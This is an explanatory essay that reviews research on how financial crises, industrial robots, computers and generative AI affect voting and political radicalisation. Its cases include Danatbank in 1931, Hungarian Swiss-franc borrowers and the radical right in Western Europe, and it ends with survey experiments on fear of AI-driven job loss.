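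That is a sizeable effect for one bank, but the Nazi vote rose by 17.2 points in the average town, and by about 16 even in towns with no exposure. As Doerr and colleagues acknowledge, comparing towns measures only the extra effect of local exposure, not the crisis's effect on Germany as a whole.

Lost income seems to explain little of the difference. Incomes fell by 7.8 percentage points more in exposed towns, but when Doerr and colleagues removed the part of the Nazi gain that they could attribute to falling incomes, the effect of Danatbank shrank by at most a tenth. But they had income figures only for 1928 and 1934, and this crude measure probably understates the role of lost income.

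A comparison with Dresdner Bank, which failed in the same crisis, gives stronger evidence that blame mattered. Towns that relied on Dresdner lost about as much income as towns that relied on Danatbank, but the Nazis made no extra gains in the Dresdner towns. The press had blamed Danatbank for the crisis, and Nazi propaganda had singled out its Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt. Dresdner also had Jews in leading positions, but the public blamed it far less.

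The effect also depended on local prejudice. Exposure to Danatbank added 6 points to the Nazi gain in towns where anti-Semitic parties had won votes before the First World War, and 1.9 points elsewhere. The first group contains only 44 towns, but Doerr and colleagues found a similar gap when they divided towns by history of pogroms. Towns with such histories did not reliably swing further to the Nazis unless they were also exposed to Danatbank. Prejudice and the bank's failure seem to have reinforced each other, as one would expect if people in trouble accept the explanation that best fits what they already believe.

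Jews also seem to have faced somewhat more persecution in exposed towns after 1933, on a measure that combines attacks on synagogues, deportations and letters to an anti-Semitic newspaper. The statistical evidence for this is weaker than for the effect on voting, and deportations in particular depended on the state as well as on local people.

In Hungary, the conflict was over debt. Before 2008, many Hungarian households had borrowed in Swiss francs because interest rates were lower than on unsubsidised loans in forints. The forint then fell sharply, and by April 2010 a franc cost about 23 per cent more. For example, a family with a franc loan originally worth 10 million forints would have owed about 12.3 million. Over roughly the same period, the far-right vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 2006 to 17 per cent in 2010, when most of it went to Jobbik.

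In *Financial Crisis, Creditor-Debtor Conflict, and Populism*, Gyöngyösi and Verner (2020) compared postcode areas to estimate how much of this rise the debts caused. Whether people borrowed in francs or forints depended largely on when they took out the loan, because the government subsidised forint loans until it cut the programme back in 2004. By their preferred estimate, the jump in franc debts added about 3 percentage points to the far-right vote, or a fifth of its total rise. The effect lasted through several elections.

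Jobbik had promised these borrowers relief, while other parties were vague or ignored them. According to SAFE (2022), a financial research institute in Frankfurt, far-right speeches in parliament also blamed international banks, the International Monetary Fund and the established parties for the borrowers' distress. Areas where more people defaulted on franc loans moved towards the far right, but defaults on forint loans made no such difference, even though those borrowers were also in distress. This fits the idea that people vote for whoever offers to help them better than the idea that distress alone radicalises them.

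It also suggests that votes for a radical party can surge without voters' opinions becoming much more radical. Gyöngyösi and Verner found that areas with more franc debt were no more likely to take the anti-migrant side in Hungary's 2016 referendum on European Union migrant quotas. Jobbik's success still helped to push the previously more moderate governing party, Fidesz, towards right-wing populism.

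Both studies help explain why financial crises differ from other slumps, but neither isolates the effect of bailouts. Both also examine a shock that hit some people harder than others within a national crisis. Everyone in Hungary lived through the crash of 2008, but the fall of the forint was a disaster mainly for people who owed Swiss francs.

### Why the Depression radicalised some countries and not others

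Among the major industrial economies, only the United States had a slump in the 1930s comparable to Germany's. In July 1932 the Nazis became the largest party in the German parliament, while no fascist party won a measurable share of the vote in American elections. De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013), in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, studied 171 elections in 28 countries between the wars to look for the reasons behind such differences.

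De Bromhead and colleagues found that the length of a slump mattered. Slow growth over the previous three years was associated with a higher vote for fascists and other right-wing extremists who wanted to overthrow the political system. Growth over only one or two years had no reliable effect once they adjusted for other influences. This fits the suspicion that financial crises do so much political damage partly because they last a long time. The study did not separate banking crises from other slumps, so its result also supports the finding that the far right gained from all kinds of slump between the wars.

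A history of democracy largely protected countries from the rise in fascist voting. The average fascist vote rose by only about 1.4 percentage points after 1929 in countries that had been democracies before 1914. In the others it rose by more than 10 points, or nearly 6 excluding Germany. Defeat in the First World War also mattered. The fascist vote rose by about 8 points in the defeated countries, again excluding Germany, and by 2.5 points elsewhere.

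These comparisons consider one characteristic at a time, and several of the defeated countries were also new democracies, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed. There were also exceptions, such as Belgium, where fascist parties went from nothing in 1929 to 18.6 per cent of the vote in 1936 even though the country had been on the winning side. Religious and ethnic divisions, which many historians have thought important, did not consistently make countries more vulnerable.

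Even where hard times helped the far right, they explain only part of its rise. The fall in Germany's growth between 1928 and 1932 would predict an increase of 4.7 percentage points in the fascist vote, or 7.8 after allowing for the country's lack of a democratic past. The actual increase was about 40 points. If two older right-wing parties count as extreme throughout, the rise is only 19 points, and the larger prediction covers around 40 per cent of it.

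Electoral rules may have played a part. Fascists did worse where small parties found it harder to enter parliament, although this result weakens once de Bromhead and colleagues allow for differences between periods. In a summary for the economics website VoxEU, they add that the danger is greater where an extreme right-wing party already exists. A party that already has members and candidates can presumably exploit a new grievance more easily.

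Communists gained much less from the Depression than fascists did, although it looked like the crisis of capitalism they had predicted. The average communist vote rose from 2.8 per cent before 1929 to a peak of 4.0 per cent afterwards, while the fascist vote rose from 1.2 to 7.4 per cent. De Bromhead and colleagues attribute this partly to the communists' strategy. In 1928 the international communist movement had told its member parties to treat social democrats as their main enemy, which ruled out alliances within the working class. Many social democrats were still waiting for capitalism to collapse by itself, while fascists promised that the government would intervene to improve people's lives.

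## How have robots and computers changed the way workers vote?

In Western Europe, people whose jobs are easiest for industrial robots to take over are more likely than others to vote for the radical right. Computers have had a more mixed effect in Britain, where they raised many workers' pay and made those workers more likely to vote and to support the governing party. Researchers learned this by comparing people or places that a technology affected heavily with those it affected less. The same approach works for a much older case, in which English farm workers turned to violence.

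### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The Swing riots, named after a mythical leader called Captain Swing, broke out in Kent in August 1830 and soon spread across 45 counties. By 1832 rural workers and craftsmen had carried out more than 3,000 acts of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had earned labourers up to half of their winter income. With a horse-powered machine, one worker could do the work of about five.

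In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared 9,674 parishes to test whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They located machines through farm surveys and newspaper advertisements, and riots through court records and news reports. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a known threshing machine and 13.6 per cent of parishes without one. After adjusting for population density, distance from the first riot and other differences, they found 0.35 to 0.39 more riots for each extra machine, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

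That comparison could mislead, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, which is something that influences where the machines went but has no other connection with riots. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Before 1830, parishes with heavy soil had seen about as much unrest as others.

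A parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a similar parish with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through machines, each machine caused about 6.4 riots (0.218/0.034).

The estimate of six riots per machine is implausibly high because most machines are missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes appear in the advertisements. If the records include about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect is roughly 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large. The poor harvest of 1830 may also explain some of the riots. If wheat did especially badly that year, wheat-growing parishes would have had another reason to riot.

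The machines were linked to less unrest where workers could find other jobs. In the half of parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, each machine was associated with only about a third as many extra riots as in the more remote half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth call these two results suggestive because they come from simple comparisons that do not use the instrumental variable.

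The Swing riots are an example of radicalisation of action. Most modern research on automation looks at votes, which are much easier to count.

### Measuring exposure to robots

Exposure is a measure of how strongly a technology is likely to affect a worker, an occupation or a region. For robots it takes some working out, because the standard figures give the number in each country and industry but not in each region. In their 2019 paper *We Were The Robots*, Anelli and colleagues followed a method that the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo had developed for the United States. A region's exposure is the sum, over all manufacturing industries, of

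the industry's share of the region's workers before the robots arrived × the robots the industry added nationally, per worker it had at the start.

Suppose a country has two manufacturing industries. Its car makers add 20 robots for every 1,000 workers, and its food producers add 2.

| | Share of workers in cars | Share of workers in food | Exposure (robots per 1,000 workers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 10% | 5% | 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.1 |
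| Region B | 1% | 10% | 0.01 × 20 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.4 |

Region A has about five times the exposure of region B, although nobody has counted the robots in either. The job shares have to come from before the robots arrived. If the car plants in region A later replaced half their workers with robots, a measure using current jobs would make the region look less exposed even though it had been hit hardest.

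Robot purchases may also depend on things that affect votes directly. Firms buy more robots when business is good, and voters may be less drawn to radical parties then. Strong local unions might influence both. Anelli and colleagues therefore used an instrument here too, replacing each country's robot figures with the average for the same industries in other countries. If foreign car makers add 15 robots per 1,000 workers and foreign food producers add 3, region A scores 1.65 and region B scores 0.45. The researchers then used only the part of a region's exposure that these foreign figures predict.

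The reasoning is that an election in northern Italy has little influence on how many robots German car makers buy. Robots spread through the same industries in many countries because the technology improved, so the foreign figures should reflect that improvement rather than local politics. They can't rule out other global causes, however. If worldwide demand for cars fell while car makers were automating, car-making regions would suffer in every country, and researchers would wrongly attribute that harm to robots.

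### Gains for the radical right

The 2019 paper covers district results from 83 parliamentary elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. Anelli and colleagues found that a one standard deviation increase in a region's exposure to robots (roughly the typical difference from the average) raised the radical right's vote share by 1.8 percentage points, compared with an average share of 5.7 per cent. Without the instrument, the estimated effect was only about 0.8 points, which makes sense if firms buy more robots in good times.

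An engineer and an assembly worker in the same town may have opposite experiences of automation, and a regional average can hide that difference. Anelli and colleagues therefore also measured exposure for about 98,000 individual voters in the European Social Survey. They didn't want to rely on people's current jobs, because a man who lost a factory job to a robot and now cleans a restaurant would look safe from automation.

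They instead estimated how likely each person would have been to hold each job in the early 1990s, given their age, sex, schooling and region. They scored each job by how easily machines could do it, then averaged the scores using those probabilities as weights. This gave the person's vulnerability, which they multiplied by the recent growth in the country's stock of robots to get the person's exposure. In a simplified example with only two jobs, machine operators have a risk score of 0.9 and nurses 0.1. A man who left school early has an 80 per cent chance of being an operator, so his vulnerability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. A woman with a degree has a 10 per cent chance, so hers is 0.18. If the number of robots grows by 10 per cent, their exposures are 0.074 and 0.018. The gap of 0.056 is slightly more than one standard deviation of exposure in the real data.

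An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to automation raised a person's chance of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points. When the risk scores were based on workers' own views about whether new technology destroys jobs, the effect was 1.3 points.

The main weakness of this measure is that everyone in a country faces the same national growth in robots, so within any one election the comparison is between people of different ages, sexes, schooling and regions. People with less schooling may prefer the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. To address this, Anelli and colleagues compared people in the same occupational class who had similar values, including views on gay rights. The estimated effect fell by about a quarter but remained clear. It also remained after they adjusted for Chinese imports and for investment in computers.

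The same three researchers studied 13 countries between 1999 and 2015 in a second paper, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021). Automation still affected voting after they adjusted for globalisation, cultural traditionalism, nativism (hostility to immigrants) and status threat. According to Bocconi University, where the three work, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, compared with average support of around 5 per cent. In northern France in 2002, where exposure varied especially widely, the gap between the most and least exposed people was as much as 6.5 points.

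The 2021 result makes it less likely that exposure to robots is just a stand-in for nativism or status threat, but these attitudes may also be part of how automation changes votes. Stanig told Dolan (2022), in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that more exposed people tend to be more nativist and to feel that their social status is under threat. If automation helps cause these attitudes, adjusting for them removes some of its effect from the estimate. Stanig also warned against reading the study as proof that economic distress is the main reason for the radical right's success.

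### Does the left gain as well?

The two papers seem to disagree about the left. In 2019, Anelli and colleagues sorted parties into four families by their economic policies and attitude to trade and international cooperation. Multiplying their estimates by one standard deviation of individual exposure gives the change in a person's chance of voting for each family.

| Party family | Change in percentage points |
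|---|---|
| Protectionist right (includes most radical-right parties) | +2.3 |
| Protectionist left | +0.4 (could be chance) |
| Pro-trade left | −1.4 |
| Liberal right | −1.4 |

Two years later, the researchers wrote that automation brings "rising support for extremist forces at both ends of the political spectrum". The passage appears in TRT World's *How automation drives support for right-wing populism* (2021).

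Part of the explanation is that the papers group parties differently. The 2019 paper's protectionist left includes any party that is to the left of its country's median on economics and more protectionist than the median, while the 2021 paper reports on the radical left separately. The 2019 estimate was also slightly positive but imprecise, and the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of nearly 2. According to PRI (2022), an American public-radio outlet, the 2021 paper found an increase of 2.8 points for the radical right and an effect a third as strong, or about 0.9 points, for the radical left. That is well within the 2019 range if both figures refer to a similar difference in exposure.

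The papers are therefore compatible. Automation probably helps the radical left a little, but in the 2019 estimates the mainstream left loses more than the protectionist left gains, so the left as a whole does not benefit. This is closer to ideological polarisation than the pattern after financial crises, when the far left made no clear gains at elections, but about three of every four extra radical votes still go to the right.

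TRT World reports the researchers' explanation for the imbalance. The radical left may offer the protection these workers want, but it tends to be too socially liberal to appeal to people whom automation has made more authoritarian and nationalist.

### Robots and the 2016 American election

American voters had no comparable choice of parties, but they could vote for Donald Trump. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Frey, Berger and Chen studied whether robots had helped Trump win the presidency in 2016. They found that counties more exposed to robots swung further towards the Republicans between 2012 and 2016, according to Gallego, Kurer and Schöll's *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (2022).

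It is less clear what those voters wanted. Frey and colleagues interpreted the swing as a vote against the incumbent Democrats. Anelli and colleagues instead emphasise that Trump's platform was nationalist and similar to those of the European radical right. That election alone can't settle the question, because Trump was both the challenger and the nationalist. An election in which Trump, or a similar candidate, was defending the presidency would be a better test. If exposed counties swung against the incumbent again, their voters probably wanted a change of government more than nationalism.

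### Fearing decline and losing a job

Workers who worry about automation and workers who have already lost their jobs don't seem to respond in the same way. In *The "Losers of Automation"*, Im, Mayer and colleagues (2019) found in European survey data that, among people who said they were coping on their present income, those in jobs at greater risk of automation were more likely to vote for the radical right. These people were "just about managing" and still had something to lose. People already in hardship were more likely to be politically apathetic, according to a summary of the research by the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW).

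In a 2020 study of routine workers, whose jobs consist largely of tasks that follow explicit rules, Thomas Kurer linked support for the populist right mainly to the fear of losing social status, and less to actually becoming poor. This agrees with Gidron and Hall's argument about people who are slightly above the bottom of the social hierarchy and afraid of falling lower.

If fear of decline changes how workers vote, unemployment figures are a poor guide to the political effect of automation. Kurer and Gallego found in 2019 that most routine workers in Britain had kept their jobs, and that the number of these jobs had fallen mainly because employers hired fewer new workers and did not replace people who retired. Many more people may therefore fear decline than have lost a job to a machine.

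People who withdraw from politics are harder to see in election results. Anelli and colleagues found that people exposed to automation felt less able to influence politics, so some of them may have stopped voting.

A radical party can also look more popular than it is when other parties' supporters stop voting. Suppose 50 of 1,000 voters, or 5 per cent, support a radical-right party. If 100 of the others stop voting, the party's share rises to 5.6 per cent (50 of 900), although it has gained no votes. This composition effect could inflate the estimates by Anelli and colleagues, because district vote shares count only people who voted, and the survey analysis includes only people who named the party they had voted for.

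Lower turnout among other parties' voters is unlikely to explain most of the result. For that alone to raise the radical right's share from 5.7 to 7.5 per cent, about a quarter of those voters would have to stop voting, and a fall in turnout that large would be easy to notice.

### Fewer union members

Trade unions might have turned the same distress into votes for the left. They encourage people to vote and present workers' problems as a matter of wages and class instead of culture or ethnicity. Stanig told Dolan in 2022 that the decline of unions was probably partly why the reaction to automation had favoured the right, and that the team was collecting data to check.

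Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025), in *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, estimated union membership by region and industry in 15 Western European countries from 2002 to 2018. Most of these countries publish only a national figure, so the researchers used surveys to estimate how likely different kinds of people were to belong to a union, and census data to work out how many people of each kind lived in each region. An increase of one standard deviation in robot exposure lowered a region's union membership rate by about 0.34 standard deviations.

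Union membership fell because employment shifted towards industries where a smaller share of workers belonged to unions to begin with. Workers in the most automated industries did not clearly leave their unions. Suppose a region has 500 factory workers, 60 per cent of them in a union, and 500 care and delivery workers, 20 per cent of them in a union. Overall membership is 40 per cent. If 200 factory jobs disappear and 200 care and delivery jobs replace them, membership falls to 32 per cent, even though the rate within each industry has not changed.

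This offers a plausible reason why workers who lose out to robots don't turn to the left. Agnolin and colleagues also cite evidence that workers outside unions are more likely to vote on cultural questions than on redistribution. But their own results concern only the first step, from robots to weaker unions. To test the rest, they would need to compare how regions equally exposed to robots voted when their unions differed in strength.

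### Workers who gain from computers

Most of these studies look for people harmed by technology, but Gallego and colleagues studied everyone in work, using surveys that followed about 61,000 people in the United Kingdom between 1997 and 2017. They measured digitalisation by the value of computers, software and communications equipment per worker in each industry. They then compared each person's responses at different times while that person worked in the same industry. This has a considerable advantage over comparing different voters, because it removes the effect of differences that stay constant, such as personality or family background.

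An extra £1,000 of equipment per worker raised the average graduate's take-home pay by about 40p an hour, or £768 a year. It lowered the pay of workers with no qualifications by about 16p an hour, or £312 a year. Workers with at least A-levels, the exams British pupils take at 18, generally gained, and they made up 61 per cent of the sample in 2015. About 20 per cent were clear losers.

Graduates, who gained from the new equipment, became more attached to mainstream politics. For every extra £1,000 of equipment, their support for the Conservatives rose by about 0.6 percentage points, their support for whichever party was in government by about 1.5 points, and their turnout by between 0.6 and 0.8 points. Turnout among less educated workers did not clearly change, so the turnout gap between the two groups widened. Most of the change in party support came after 2010, when the Conservatives were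 in government, so graduates may have been rewarding the governing party, supporting the party whose economic policies suited them, or both.

Workers with no qualifications seem to have moved towards the UK Independence Party, but the estimate is very imprecise. They were only about 4 per cent of the sample in the years when the survey recorded support for the party. Support for Labour did not clearly rise or fall. The study probably understates the anger of people who lost out, because its main comparison covers only workers who stayed in the same industry. Britain's electoral system also gives people less reason to support small parties.

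Gallego and colleagues conclude that digitalisation probably adds to polarisation even though it benefits the majority. A technology can make most people more content and still polarise the population. In a hypothetical group of four people who all score 5 on a scale of discontent, three might fall to 4 and the fourth rise to 8. The average would still be 5, but the variance would rise from 0 to 3 and one person would now be in the extreme tail.

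All of these are effects of an uneven shock. In 2017 more than 90 per cent of the robots in the United Kingdom were in manufacturing, and car makers had the largest share. Anelli and colleagues (2019) compare people only with others in the same country at the same election, so their estimates leave out any effect that robots had on everyone's mood and cannot simply be added up to a national total.

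A shock that reached nearly everyone would differ from the one caused by robots in at least two ways. Workers would find it harder to escape than English labourers did when they lived near a growing industrial town. Fewer people would also be visibly doing well out of the change, which might reduce resentment. These differences work in opposite directions, so the effect of robots on votes is a poor guide to the size, or even the direction, of the effect of a shared shock.

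## Is AI putting economic pressure on a whole population?

By 2026, far more people expected AI to take jobs than had lost a job to it. Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, reported in June that AI had already eliminated more than 115,000 jobs that year, but did not explain the counting method. Such counts may be too high if companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, or too low if they leave out junior jobs that companies have stopped filling because of AI.

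Even at face value, the reported job losses are small beside the number of people AI could affect. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, estimates that 37.1 million American workers are in jobs highly exposed to AI. The reported losses come to about one for every 320 of these workers. About 26.5 million of them are in jobs where people are generally well placed to find other work. Another 6.1 million are badly placed, partly because they have little in savings.

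Balcazar writes in *AI taking your job isn't the only problem, it's dividing workers too* that the threat of unemployment from AI seems to have materialised only for early-career workers, with more modest effects at other ages.

Job counts would also miss any pressure that came through pay. Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. It can fall even when the economy grows and pay rises. If output grows from 100 to 110 and workers' income rises from 60 to 62, workers are better off, but their share has dropped from 60 to about 56 per cent. Whether they feel poorer depends on whether they compare themselves with last year or with shareholders. Balcazar reports that workers are getting a smaller share of a growing economy. Earlier technologies also reduced labour's share, so a low figure today does not by itself measure AI's effect.

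People expect much greater job losses from AI than have been measured. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found that 66 per cent of people surveyed in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. People are less worried about their own jobs. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), which surveyed four countries in mid-2026, found that 37 per cent of workers thought AI would probably replace their job within ten years, while 60 per cent thought this unlikely. The two surveys cover different countries, so the comparison is rough, but both suggest that far more people fear job losses than have experienced them. That could matter politically, because among workers exposed to earlier automation, fear of decline increased support for the radical right more than actual poverty did.

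### Exposure among office workers

Industrial robots took over repetitive physical tasks, and earlier software took over office tasks that followed explicit rules. Generative AI can also do work whose rules nobody has written down, such as research, programming and drafting presentations. According to Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts*, earlier automation mainly disrupted the work of less educated, lower-paid people, and AI so far looks significantly different. Workers seem to have noticed this difference, since 40 per cent of white-collar workers in Jacobs's survey thought AI would probably replace their job, compared with 29 per cent of manual and service workers.

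Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), in *The political geography of AI exposure*, worked out which American counties' workers are most exposed to AI. They used Anthropic's exposure estimates for each occupation, which are based on what people actually use its Claude model for. The estimates give a use twice as much weight when Claude completes the task with little human input as when a person works through it with Claude. A county's exposure is the average score of its workers' occupations, so, like a region's exposure to robots, it depends on the local mix of jobs.

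A high exposure score doesn't mean that people have lost work, because a programmer who gets more done with Claude and earns more as a result also adds to a county's exposure.

Of the 100 counties most exposed to AI, 62 voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, including Manhattan, San Francisco and Seattle's King County. Those 62 hold three-quarters of the 100 counties' population. Republican districts were more exposed to older kinds of automation. According to Brookings' *Automation perpetuates the red-blue divide*, machines could do 47.5 per cent of work tasks in the average Republican congressional district after the 2018 elections, and 44.7 per cent in the average Democratic one.

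Muro and colleagues stress that their result is only a correlation. Office jobs cluster in cities, which also lean Democratic for other reasons, such as having better educated residents. County results also don't show how the exposed workers themselves voted. Muro and colleagues' suggestion that the most Democratic counties may become home to some of the AI era's most agitated voters is a forecast. They also cite evidence that places which adopt AI gain jobs and educated residents, which helps the Democrats for reasons unrelated to grievance.

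*AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) describes exposure to AI as relatively confined to particular cities and states. It looks less confined in the state figures, which are between 13 and 17 per cent in places such as Massachusetts, New York, California and Washington, D.C., and between 10 and 11 per cent in Mississippi, Wyoming, North Dakota and Nevada, which ranks last. The most exposed of these places is less than twice as exposed as the least. If exposure did lead to lost work, few parts of the country would avoid it entirely, so AI could come closer to a shared shock than industrial robots did.

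### What people value in work, and what they fear from AI

To find out what people would lose besides their wages, Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. The polling organisation More in Common carried out the survey. Google DeepMind, which builds AI, supported the survey and employs Jacobs, who is also affiliated with Oxford.

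Respondents rated the importance of pay, learning, belonging, recognition and other aspects of work. Jacobs sorted 6,224 of the respondents into four profiles according to which aspects they rated highest.

| Profile | What these workers value most | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Purpose, learning and contributing to society | 33% |
| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% |
| Community | Belonging and meeting people | 23% |
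| Status-driven | Recognition from others | 17% |

The profiles were about equally common among rich and poor workers, but they varied between countries. In the United States 38 per cent of workers were transactional, compared with 19 per cent in Denmark. The overall split depends partly on how Jacobs handled ties. About a third of workers gave their top rating to more than one kind of reward, and Jacobs assigned them to whichever of those rewards the fewest workers had rated that highly. As a result, many workers who gave pay their top rating ended up in another profile.

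Jacobs uses a simple formula for the guaranteed income that would persuade someone to leave a job:

income needed = current pay + (non-money value of working − non-money value of not working) ÷ value of one more unit of money

Suppose a woman earns 100 units of money from a job that also gives her purpose and company worth 30 points to her. If she lost the job, she could find 20 points' worth elsewhere. If each extra unit of money is worth half a point to her, she would need 20 more units to compensate for the 10 points she lost, or 120 in total. A government that replaced her whole wage would still leave her 20 units short.

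About three-quarters of respondents said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their current pay. A fifth would refuse even 120 per cent of their pay, with the share higher among intrinsic workers (23 per cent) than transactional ones (14 per cent). Status-driven workers would accept the lowest income to leave, and more than half of them planned to look for other paid work or start a business. Jacobs concludes that replacing incomes may be necessary but not sufficient. The answers support this for a sizeable minority, though choosing to leave a job is different from losing it to automation.

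Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry also tended to expect it to harm their country's politics, but those who expected AI to replace their own job were, if anything, less pessimistic about politics. The table shows the change in political pessimism, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in each expectation.

| Profile | Expects harm to jobs in own industry | Expects AI to replace own job |
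|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +0.54 | −0.19 |
| Transactional | +0.41 | −0.08 |
| Community | +0.51 | −0.22 |
| Status-driven | +0.48 | −0.30 |

One reason for the difference is that many people who expect to lose their job to AI still view it favourably, and those who expect to move to a better job have little reason to despair. Among workers who expected to be replaced, 54 per cent of the status-driven group thought AI would improve the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23 per cent of the transactional group.

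The link between expecting AI to harm one's industry and political pessimism may be partly an artefact of the questions. "Pessimism" here means expecting AI to have a bad effect on national politics, so someone who dislikes AI would probably give gloomy answers to both questions. Jacobs accepts that this explains some of the link. Separate questions in the British survey are better evidence. Respondents who expected more harm to jobs in their industry were more inclined to think that the system is rigged for the rich and powerful, by 0.15 to 0.30 standard deviations depending on the profile.

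In the question closest to measuring radicalisation of opinion, Jacobs asked Britons whether they would dismantle or "burn down" broken institutions. Expected harm to jobs was associated with slightly more support for this among intrinsic and transactional workers, by 0.14 and 0.10 standard deviations, but not among status-driven workers. Across the four countries, expected harm was not associated with more support for right-wing or populist parties, and intrinsic and status-driven workers who expected it were slightly less likely to support them. The party results differ from the findings on robots in Western Europe, although those studies estimated exposure from people's backgrounds, whereas Jacobs asked about expectations.

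Jacobs surveyed people only once, so the results can't show whether fear of AI makes people lose faith in politics or whether people who already distrust the system expect the worst from AI. Also, the Indian sample is unrepresentative, because 77 per cent were graduates.

*Automation and the radicalization of America*, a 2021 Brookings commentary by Jacobs, linked automation to despair before generative AI became widespread. It combined American election surveys from 1990 to 2016 with estimates of how easily machines could do each respondent's job. People in the most automatable jobs scored 6.65 per cent lower on an index of political optimism, and 12.65 per cent lower after 2000. They were also less engaged in politics and more likely to value obedience over individuality. They leaned left on economics, but their preference for the Democrats had disappeared by the 2000s.

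Despite the title, these indexes did not measure support for political violence. The figures are also unadjusted comparisons of groups that differed in education, race and income as well as in their jobs. They show that part of the population was discontented, but not that automation was the cause.

### Experiments on the threat to jobs

Experiments can show what causes what because researchers randomly choose who hears about the threat. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) described AI to some people as replacing jobs and to others as creating them. They tested 1,202 people in the United Kingdom, then repeated the experiment with 1,200 in the United States. People who read about job replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with the future of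 AI.

The same pattern appears in their survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries, where those who saw AI as replacing jobs were less satisfied with democracy. But the experiments compare bad news about jobs with good news, so some of the difference may have arisen because the promise of new jobs raised trust, not because the threat lowered it. In LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, Granulo takes an encouraging message from the results, suggesting that people's beliefs might change if they heard that democratic choices can still shape AI's future.

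Distrust did not lead to mobilisation in the larger experiment by Battiston and colleagues. They assigned 11,418 people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about automation and AI, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

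Participants could then choose a petition to support. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign any petition, and the statements overall reduced support for the more extreme petitions. "Extreme" here means one-sided on AI policy, not revolutionary. The statements also brought opinions closer together, because pessimistic arguments had more effect on people who started out positive about the technology, and optimistic arguments had more effect on those who started out negative. About 43 per cent of the sample said they would sign a petition but only around 3 per cent did, so stated intentions may be weak evidence of what people will do.

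Telling people that the threat is close seems to make little difference. In an experiment with 2,440 American adults, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some participants that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave the rest no forecast. According to UC Merced's summary, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the warnings together made people more concerned about unemployment, but the nearer dates did not generally worry them more. None of the warnings changed support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

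We can learn little from this null result about how people would react if they believed the warning. Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, and most participants didn't change their minds about when automation would affect them, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*.

Information may have more effect when it is more personal. In a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, described by Battiston and colleagues, workers watched an AI model perform the most frequent core task of their own occupation. This affected their support for restrictions such as an automation tax, but not for ordinary redistribution. *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, an earlier American study by Golin and Rauh, found that people who feared losing their job to robots or AI were more likely to hold populist attitudes, though this was only a correlation.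 Giving workers information about the risk to their occupation changed their views on taxes and government handouts.

Together, these experiments provide more evidence of distrust and demands for regulation than of radicalisation. But they test the effects of only a few minutes of reading or watching, and losing a job is a much stronger treatment.

### If job losses and a financial crisis came together

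A financial crisis could turn AI's uneven losses into a shared shock. Jacobs notes that over the past forty years, technological change and financialisation, the growing importance of finance in the economy, have together shifted economic power. AI and finance could interact through household debt.

A household that earns 4,000 a month and spends 1,200 on its mortgage and 2,200 on other essentials has 600 left over. If AI reduces its earnings by a fifth, to 3,200, it is 200 short every month, because its mortgage payment hasn't changed. Savings of 2,400 would cover the shortfall for a year. If many households ran out of savings at once, banks would make losses and might lend less to everyone, including plumbers and nurses whose work AI had barely affected.

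Economic pressure could also come from the companies that build AI. If they borrowed heavily to build data centres and then earned less than expected, they would cut investment and might fail to repay their lenders. Construction workers would lose work, and people whose pensions are invested in shares would lose savings. This would become a banking crisis only if the banks themselves were in serious trouble.

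Each of these two routes makes the other somewhat less likely. One likely reason for a fall in AI investment is that AI proves less useful than investors hoped, in which case it should also replace fewer workers. Both could happen together if AI became very capable and competition pushed its price so low that companies could replace staff with it while its developers struggled to repay their debts.

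| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| New technology lowers labour's share of income | Economists have found this for earlier technologies |
| AI lowers earnings across most of a workforce | Conjecture; the clearest losses are among young workers |
| AI job losses cause widespread defaults | Conjecture |
| Household debt raises the far-right vote | Observed in Hungary after 2008, where one party promised borrowers relief |
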